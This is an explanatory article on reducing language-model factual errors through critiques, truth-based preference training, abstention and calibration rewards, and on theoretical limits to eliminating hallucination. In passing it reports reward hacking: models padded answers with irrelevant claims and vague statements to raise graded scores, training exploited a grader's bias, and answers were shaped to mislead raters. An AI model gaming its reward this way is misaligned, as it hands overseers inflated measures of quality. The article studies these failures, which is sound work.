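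CriticGPT also helped people find errors outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not programming tasks. When it flagged a problem, a second person read the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount 6% of the time.

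The fourfold difference probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which were presumably worse than average. Some raters may also have accepted false criticisms because they sounded authoritative, as the crowdworkers did with assertive answers. Even if only some of the criticisms were right, many answers that OpenAI had been using as good examples contained errors that the first rater missed.

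OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. That work was about recognising distress and responding with care, so it doesn't show how much experts would reduce factual errors.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings to see whether it made fewer errors, because that would have been expensive. They assumed that finding more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might introduce new and more consistent biases. Such biases could cancel some of the benefit. A majority vote can correct many mistakes when a hundred raters each make different ones, but most of them may miss the same error if they all rely on a critic that missed it.

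## Which changes to feedback and grading remove more errors?

Convincing false answers can be reduced by helping raters find errors, or by rewarding truth instead of approval. A program can check answers against a reference text, and training can then favour those that pass. In experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, several such methods have cut error rates by 40% to 80%. The models make fewer errors mostly by leaving out doubtful claims or declining to answer, so it also matters how many correct statements they omit.

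### Ranking answers by truth

Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that a professional needs about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. The paper's method still uses DPO, but the preferred answer in each pair is chosen by software instead of a person.

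For the training data, Llama-1-7B, an open model from Meta, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split them into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The biography with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer in each pair about the same person. This produced 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in total, without human ratings.

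Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF, made 6.4 errors and 19.0 correct claims per biography. The same base model trained on truth-ranked pairs made 2.0 errors and 17.1 correct claims, so the share of false claims fell from 25% to about 10%. On medical questions, the share fell from 36% to 22%, and the number of correct claims rose. The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on truth-ranked pairs, because the chat model is a general assistant that was not trained specifically for these tasks. Applying the same method to the chat model reduced errors per biography only to 4.1 and barely improved medical answers.

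The same software scored the answers in training and in testing, which could inflate the result. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check biographies from a Llama-1 model. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the automatic score did.

A second version of the method needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, asks a model 20 times and scores the claim by how often the most common answer comes up. This cut errors almost as much, to 2.1 per biography, but left only 11.3 correct claims. It also can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

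Later methods refine the training signal. *FLAME* (2024) adds a separate reward model for factuality, because a single preference score may give accuracy too little weight. *Mask-DPO* (2025) learns only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers. If a ten-sentence history of the Forth Bridge is rejected for one wrong date, training no longer makes the nine correct sentences less likely. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds preference pairs from several automatic measures, none reliable alone.

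F-DPO, the variant of DPO from Chaduvula and colleagues, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and swaps the pairs in which the less factual answer won. The extra weight for pairs that differ in accuracy comes from a penalty in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\Delta\big]\Big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. The main experiments used $\lambda=100$. In standard DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. With $\beta=0.1$, it drops from 50% of its maximum at the start to 12% when the difference between the two $h_\theta$ terms reaches 20. With the penalty, the weight is still almost at its maximum at that difference.

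The table shows hallucination rates for the five models on which the team tested the two changes separately.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Swapping only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
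| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

The fivefold drop for Qwen3-8B calls for some caution, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. For a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose even on the main test, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

The grader also seems to have penalized more than factual errors. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied with a request to break encryption, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and gave a refusal a 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't depend on this grader, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. So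 F-DPO does seem to make models more truthful, though probably by less than the headline figure.

### Checking answers against documents

A fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model changes. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own current answers. They took real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and stored up to ten web pages for each request. During training, a larger model compared each new answer with the most relevant passages. The answer scored 1 if it contradicted none of the passages and 0 otherwise.

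The table compares this all-or-nothing reward with others on Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects. For the short answers, the prompt allowed "I don't know". The last column shows how highly a model rated the answers to AlpacaEval's general requests.

| Further training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
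| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on truth-ranked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality, as judged by another model, made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

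The graded reward, which measured the share of supported claims, worked much better, but models could raise their scores without correcting any errors. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.9. The all-or-nothing reward gives the answer 0 until both false claims are gone. Chen and colleagues saw models exploit the graded reward by adding such irrelevant claims and by replacing details with vague statements that are hard to get wrong.

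The team succeeded by checking the whole answer for contradictions and giving no partial credit. Pass-or-fail scoring was not enough by itself, because the graded reward remained sensitive to style even after the team converted it to pass or fail at a cut-off of 0.5. When the team asked its checking model for a rating from 0 to 10, training exploited that model's bias toward certain kinds of answer.

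Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims cut were ones the checker could not support. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was the same as before, so the model's knowledge had not changed much.

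"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it scores 1, the same as a right answer. If only the reward mattered, always abstaining would be the safest policy. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. In the ideal solution from the second section, right answers and abstentions get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them stays the same while wrong answers disappear. A model that starts with 30% right dates for the Forth Bridge, 20% abstentions and 50% wrong dates ends with 60% right dates and 40% abstentions. For the obscure footbridge, it ends with about 5% right dates and 95% abstentions. When the drift penalty was too weak, the researchers got short, uninformative answers.

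### Why a guess never loses

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is then always the best policy, because a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer containing errors. Developers who pick the model with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

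The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as in Goldberg's scoring scheme. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but by its own formula that is the penalty for $t=2/3$.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it gains $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average. At 70% it should abstain, since answering would lose an average of 0.2 points.

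A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got slightly more questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it ranks higher when only right answers count, but it also got far more wrong. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, o4-mini averages −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.56. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which earns 0, but neither model had been told about such a penalty.

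Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in each question, as some exams for people do, and to change the established benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the established benchmarks still reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer, because one model can adapt to each stated penalty and do best under all of them, whereas hidden penalties favor cautious models under some rules and bold ones under others. *I-CALM* (2026) tries the idea on models already in use by putting the payoffs in the prompt, without retraining.

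All of this assumes that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. GPT-4's calibration got worse after training on human feedback, so the penalty would have helped it less than calculated.

### Rewards for abstention and honest confidence

The same scoring can serve as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over all four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B. The model abstained on almost all the remaining questions.

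| Further training | Wrong, no documents | Right, no documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

RLHF did little for accuracy here, though a different set of preferences might have worked better. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions, as expected from the argument about guessing. With documents, TruthRL produced about eight fewer right answers per 100 questions than that reward, and 29 fewer wrong ones. The loss of right answers was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B without documents, where right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong ones from 61.4% to 12.9%.

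The middle score matters because the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If one answer is "I don't know" and the rest are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing. With three levels, the abstention scores highest and is reinforced. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest instead. Wei and colleagues also tried marking in advance which questions the model couldn't answer, by sampling 256 responses to each. This didn't improve on the simple reward, perhaps because the set of questions a model can answer changes during training.

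They then varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores $a$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions at two penalties, calculated from their CRAG results.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
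|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The version trained for a 50% threshold does best when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and the one trained for 75% does best when the penalty is 3. Each reward therefore produced roughly the intended caution, but a developer has to choose one in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) removes that limit by training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

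Abstention rewards can also fail. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training can collapse. One possible cause is that GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If every sampled answer is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, and the comparison gives the model no signal to start answering again.

A model can instead give its best answer together with a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one to do so. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

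$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that highest average is $p^2$. A model therefore gets the most reward on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. An answer that is 60% likely to be right gets an average reward of 0.36 with a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 with a stated confidence of 100%.

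The logarithmic score, a common alternative with no upper limit on its penalty, can give a model a higher score for being wrong on purpose than for answering honestly. An honest answer with 50% confidence earns $0.5-\log 2\approx-0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. On other kinds of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.40 before either kind of training.

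Nearly four in ten HotpotQA answers were still wrong. The method makes errors easier to spot, but readers see fewer of them only if someone hides or flags the low-confidence answers. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models to answer from documents or abstain. It measures confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens instead of asking for a confidence figure.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its errors without correcting them. They attribute these errors to common facts crowding out rare ones. If the training text describes one brand's shoes as red a thousand times as often as it describes another's as blue, the model may learn that shoes are red. Their method finds the wrong answers to which a base model assigns the highest probability, then uses DPO to favour the true answer over them, alongside ordinary training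 on the fact.

On PopQA, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 16% to 49%, compared with 39% for ordinary further training. Of the methods here, it comes closest to teaching facts, but it needs a correct answer for every fact it teaches. Liu and colleagues also found less room for improvement in models that had already learned to follow instructions.

### When reasoning training adds errors

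Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model more truthful. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared open models with versions trained to reason at length. On TruthfulQA, untruthful answers rose from 47% for DeepSeek-V3 to 55% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 74% for Llama-3.1-8B to 91% for a reasoning version of it. The pattern was the same on two other tests.

In several of these comparisons, the small reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written solutions, which is the situation Schulman worried about, and not through reinforcement learning. Some scores are also suspiciously low. On HaluEval, where the model picks the true answer from two, one small model was right only 12% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so something other than false beliefs, perhaps unusable answer formats, must have contributed. And OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o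 on all three tests.

The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 is harder to dismiss. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer does not assess those steps. It also does not help a model that always produces the same wrong answer, because every attempt scores 0.

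The training method FSPO checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Training discourages a contradicted sentence even when the final answer is right, and encourages a supported one even when the answer is wrong. The training data combined 2,000 factual questions with 8,000 mathematical problems. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's untruthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 62% to 42%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65% to 90%. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced some of that gain, but FSPO did better than the same training without the sentence checks. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not further improve results on HaluEval.

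### What is left for people to do

Of these methods, only F-DPO trains on people's preferences between answers, and those preferences come from a public collection that models helped judge. People still wrote the Wikipedia articles and most of the reference answers that the other methods depend on. They also write the grader's instructions, including distinctions that sound minor. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), for instance, instructs a grading model to separate answers that call a question unanswerable from those that decline it in other ways.

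Someone must also decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, which fact-checking cannot determine. A penalty of 1 may suit a pub quiz but be far too low for a question about a drug dose.

Preferences are still useful because people want more than truth. GPT-4 rated the answers of Tian and colleagues' Llama-1 model less conversational after truth-ranked training in 78% of cases. Chen and colleagues started with a model that had already finished its ordinary training, and used the drift penalty to keep what it had learned.

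Perhaps the most valuable human work is checking the graders, since a grader's blind spot affects every answer it scores. Wei and colleagues regraded their CRAG results with three different models and got error rates between 18% and 20%. That agreement is reassuring, but models can share mistakes, which people can find by checking a small sample. If a grader and careful human checkers disagree on about a quarter of claims, a random sample of 800 claims is enough to measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points, however many answers the grader scores.

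## Why can errors not be eliminated entirely?

Better rewards cut error rates in experiments, sometimes by four fifths, but rarely to near zero. Researchers disagree about whether any method could remove errors completely. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that no language model can be free of them. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that errors are inevitable only in base models. It gives the counterexample of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which never makes an error because it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

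The two papers make different assumptions about what a model has to answer. Any proof that errors must occur has to rule out a model that declines whenever it is unsure. Proving that some errors must remain also doesn't prove that they can't become rare. At one error per million answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day would still make 1,000 errors daily, but most users would never see one.

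### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models must make errors at a rate that depends on their training text. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If a model made up such statements, almost all would be false. The proof doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. Kalai and Vempala assumed training text without errors and a world that never changes, so false or outdated text would add errors.

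OpenAI's paper extends the result by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. The judging test draws half its statements from true text and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The base model acts as the judge, accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of false statements. If it misjudges a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ of the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of false statements in what it writes is

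$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in true text. A calibrated model has $\delta=0$.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model sometimes writes it. The second is rejecting a true statement, which happens when its probability is at or below that threshold. A calibrated model writes such low-probability statements as often as they occur in true text. Each true one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output, and the rest of the low-probability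 statements it writes are false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

Producing a correct answer is harder than judging whether a proposed answer is correct. For example, someone who knows nothing about a person can judge a proposed birthday correctly half the time by tossing a coin, but has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date.

### Facts that appear only once

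Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So if the next birthday question comes from the same mix of people, there is about a 20% chance that it is about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

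If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can only guess it, and the guess is wrong 364 times in 365. A calibrated base model does guess, because text that mentions a birthday almost always gives a date instead of "I don't know". The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is used to estimate how common such people are. If that share is 20%, the model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays that appear once, so the unavoidable errors concern the people whose birthdays never appear.

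The exact theorem in OpenAI's paper covers prompts and abstentions. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $N$ the number of examples, and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta.$$

With $\mathrm{sr}=20\%$, $m=364$, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19%. With a million examples it is only 8%, because the allowance for chance is larger. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the guaranteed minimum for calibrated models in general cannot be much higher.

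In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts in the training text can predict the error rate of a well-calibrated model.

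More text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which reduces repetition.

### Why the limit applies to base models

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If $\delta$ isn't zero, the model could give real text higher probability by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. Pretraining therefore tends to push $\delta$ towards zero, and the minimum error rate applies when $\delta$ is near zero.

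Training on human feedback has a different goal, so it can break calibration and lower the error rate below this minimum. Kalai and Vempala interpret GPT-4's loss of calibration after RLHF this way, though they note that OpenAI measured it on multiple-choice questions rather than on generated text. Losing calibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because a model also loses calibration when it becomes overconfident in its wrong answers.

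A model can avoid the limit by declining to answer some questions. In the birthday example, human feedback cannot teach a model the missing birthdays, but it can teach the model to decline when asked for them. A model that recognises every unfamiliar person could answer 80% of the questions correctly and decline the other 20%. A more realistic model might recognise 90% of the unfamiliar people and mistake 5% of the familiar ones for unfamiliar. It would answer 76% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and decline 22%, including 4% that it could have answered correctly.

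A model that gives up calibration still makes errors if it doesn't learn to decline to answer. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. They kept two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If at most $K$ statements are true and $|U|$ are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. If that chance is one in 1,000 and 30% of a model's output is new, on average at least 29.97% of its output is false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't help unless it makes the model produce fewer new statements.

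The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true suits birthdays but not arithmetic or geography. A model that has read that town A lies north of town B, and B north of town C, can correctly conclude that A lies north of C. Das and Srivastava's framework also counts a statement as true only if it can occur in the source of the training text. Their result therefore shows that a model can't safely invent arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that a model can't draw new conclusions.

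### Errors that a better model could avoid

Many model errors do not come from facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala expected most published articles to appear there several times, in other papers' references and on their authors' websites, so they saw no statistical reason for models to invent references. Yet GPT-3.5 invented more than half of its references in one study. These errors must have another cause, perhaps a limit on how much a model can store.

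Some errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model reads text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that probably had similar training data, spelled the word out and reliably counted one.

A common association can also outweigh the facts stated in a question. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein because the training text mentions him so often alongside relativity. Their theory predicts this error when the association is strong enough and the model hasn't learned to weigh it together with the rest of the question. Better training could teach the model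 to do this, so these errors are not inevitable.

### Questions that no program can answer

Xu and colleagues use a different argument, which applies to any computer program and doesn't depend on calibration or rare facts. They imagine a world where every question has one correct answer, and they count any other answer as a hallucination. They then construct a world of this kind where every model on a given list answers at least one question wrong.

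The construction is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list the models and the questions, and record each model's answer to each question. We then define the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. In this small example, each correct answer is one more than the corresponding model's answer, shown in bold.

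| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | **7** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 3 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues number the models and choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that position in the list. Model 1 is therefore wrong from question 1 onward, model 2 from question 2 onward, and every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Further training doesn't help, because the list can include every version of every model at every stage of training.

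The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that the models get some wrong. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not that it errs on questions people ask in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one. This argument is most convincing for real mathematical problems that exceed a model's computing power, such as their example of listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 1,024 such strings of length 10 and about a quadrillion of length 50, too many for any model to write out. Even here, a model can avoid a false answer by saying that the list is too long.

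Letting a model abstain doesn't remove the limit altogether. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer if it may decline but must never be wrong. Suppose a program answered "yes" to every statement that the axioms of ordinary arithmetic prove and "no" to every statement that they disprove, with any response allowed for the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have long known that no program that always finishes can do this. A program that never errs must therefore decline some statements that can be proved or disproved.

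A program that is allowed to run forever avoids this limit. It can go through all possible proofs and stop when it finds one that settles the question. But someone who has waited an hour can't tell whether the program will ever produce an answer.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but reject its practical importance. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million requests.

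They also prove that enough correct training data can make errors as rare as one likes, whatever the true answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty answer to anything else. If the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, the training data will include nearly all the common ones once there is enough of it.

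The amount of data required is enormous, because there are more than $10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that no method can manage with much less data without assuming something about language. Real language has patterns, so a practical model needs far less. Their result shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why today's models make frequent errors, but it doesn't show how rare errors can become with a realistic amount of data.

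Later work shows that an error count can grow forever while the error rate falls to zero. A model that errs on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th answers, and so on, has made only seven errors after a million answers. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study algorithms that see true statements one at a time and must produce new ones. They construct problems on which no algorithm can guarantee that its errors will ever stop, but some algorithm can bring its error rate down to zero. For any rate, such as 5%, they also construct a problem on which that is the lowest error rate an algorithm can reach.

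These problems involve uncountably many possible sets of true statements. For countable collections, earlier work showed that an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite number of them, although it may produce only a vanishing share of all true statements. None of these theorems establishes whether everyday questions resemble the countable or the uncountable case, so they don't set a minimum error rate for ChatGPT.

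### What feedback can add, and where it runs out

Theory also gives a reason to collect feedback. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a program can learn to tell if a model makes false statements. If the program sees only true examples, it generally can't, because a statement missing from those examples may be either true or false. If it also sees false examples labelled as false, it always can in the long run, provided that there are only countably many possible sets of true statements.

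The proof applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long that may be, and it assumes that every label is correct. Ordinary preference training doesn't provide such labels, since raters compare whole answers. Real feedback also covers only a negligible share of the questions people could ask, so the model has to generalise from it to the rest.

When human feedback corrects a model, habits such as abstaining carry over to new questions better than individual facts do. Developers can try to correct facts one at a time by changing the parameters associated with each, a method called knowledge editing. Liu and colleagues point out that making a large number of these edits can damage a model's other abilities.

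Feedback can also go out of date. If labellers correctly reward a model for naming a country's prime minister in March and that prime minister is replaced in June, the earlier training makes the outdated answer more likely. The model can't detect the change without new information.

Some questions have no agreed answer. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A model can accurately report this result. But when people disagree about values or how to interpret evidence, a majority of raters may decide which answer training rewards. Collecting more ratings would measure the majority's view more precisely, but it would not make that view true.

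*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method, though it describes the boundary as soft. The table shows the problems most relevant to factual errors, along with developments since the paper that earlier sections covered.

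| Problem | Classification in 2023 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable | CriticGPT's critiques helped people find more errors, but also raised false alarms |
| RLHF harms calibration | Tractable | A reward for honest confidence nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy on one test |
| Raters can't judge difficult answers well | Fundamental | Critiques help, but raters can still miss errors that the critic also misses |
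| Answers can mislead raters | Fundamental | Wen and colleagues confirmed this experimentally, and rewarding correct answers reduced it |
| Good feedback is expensive | Fundamental | Software can check claims against documents, but makes mistakes of its own |
| Training exploits flaws in the reward model | Fundamental | All-or-nothing checks against documents were harder to exploit than graded scores |

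More time alone does not ensure that people catch the errors in difficult answers. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

Much of the progress on the fundamental problems has come from replacing human approval with a check against documents or known answers. That fits the 2023 classification, because training on such a check is no longer RLHF. A fundamental limit of RLHF is therefore not necessarily a fundamental limit of language models. Poor performance on new kinds of questions may be a limit of both, because it can occur even if every reward in training was correct, and replacing the raters doesn't solve it.

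### The cost of checking rare errors

As errors become rarer, it takes more work to find them or to show that they are rare. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, and someone checks $n$ randomly chosen answers. The chance that all of them are correct is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in $N$, the checker needs enough error-free answers to satisfy

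$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx 3N.$$

The table applies the estimates that Tian and colleagues cited for checking a short biography by hand, about nine minutes and $4 each.

| Error rate to establish | Error-free answers needed | Checking time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 45 hours | $1,200 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 450 hours | $12,000 |
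| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 4,500 hours | $120,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 450,000 hours | $12 million |

Checking the answers in the last row would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. If the check finds one error, the number of answers needed rises from about $3N$ to $4.7N$. The result also applies only to the version of the model that produced the answers and to the mix of questions in the sample, so a new release requires a new check.

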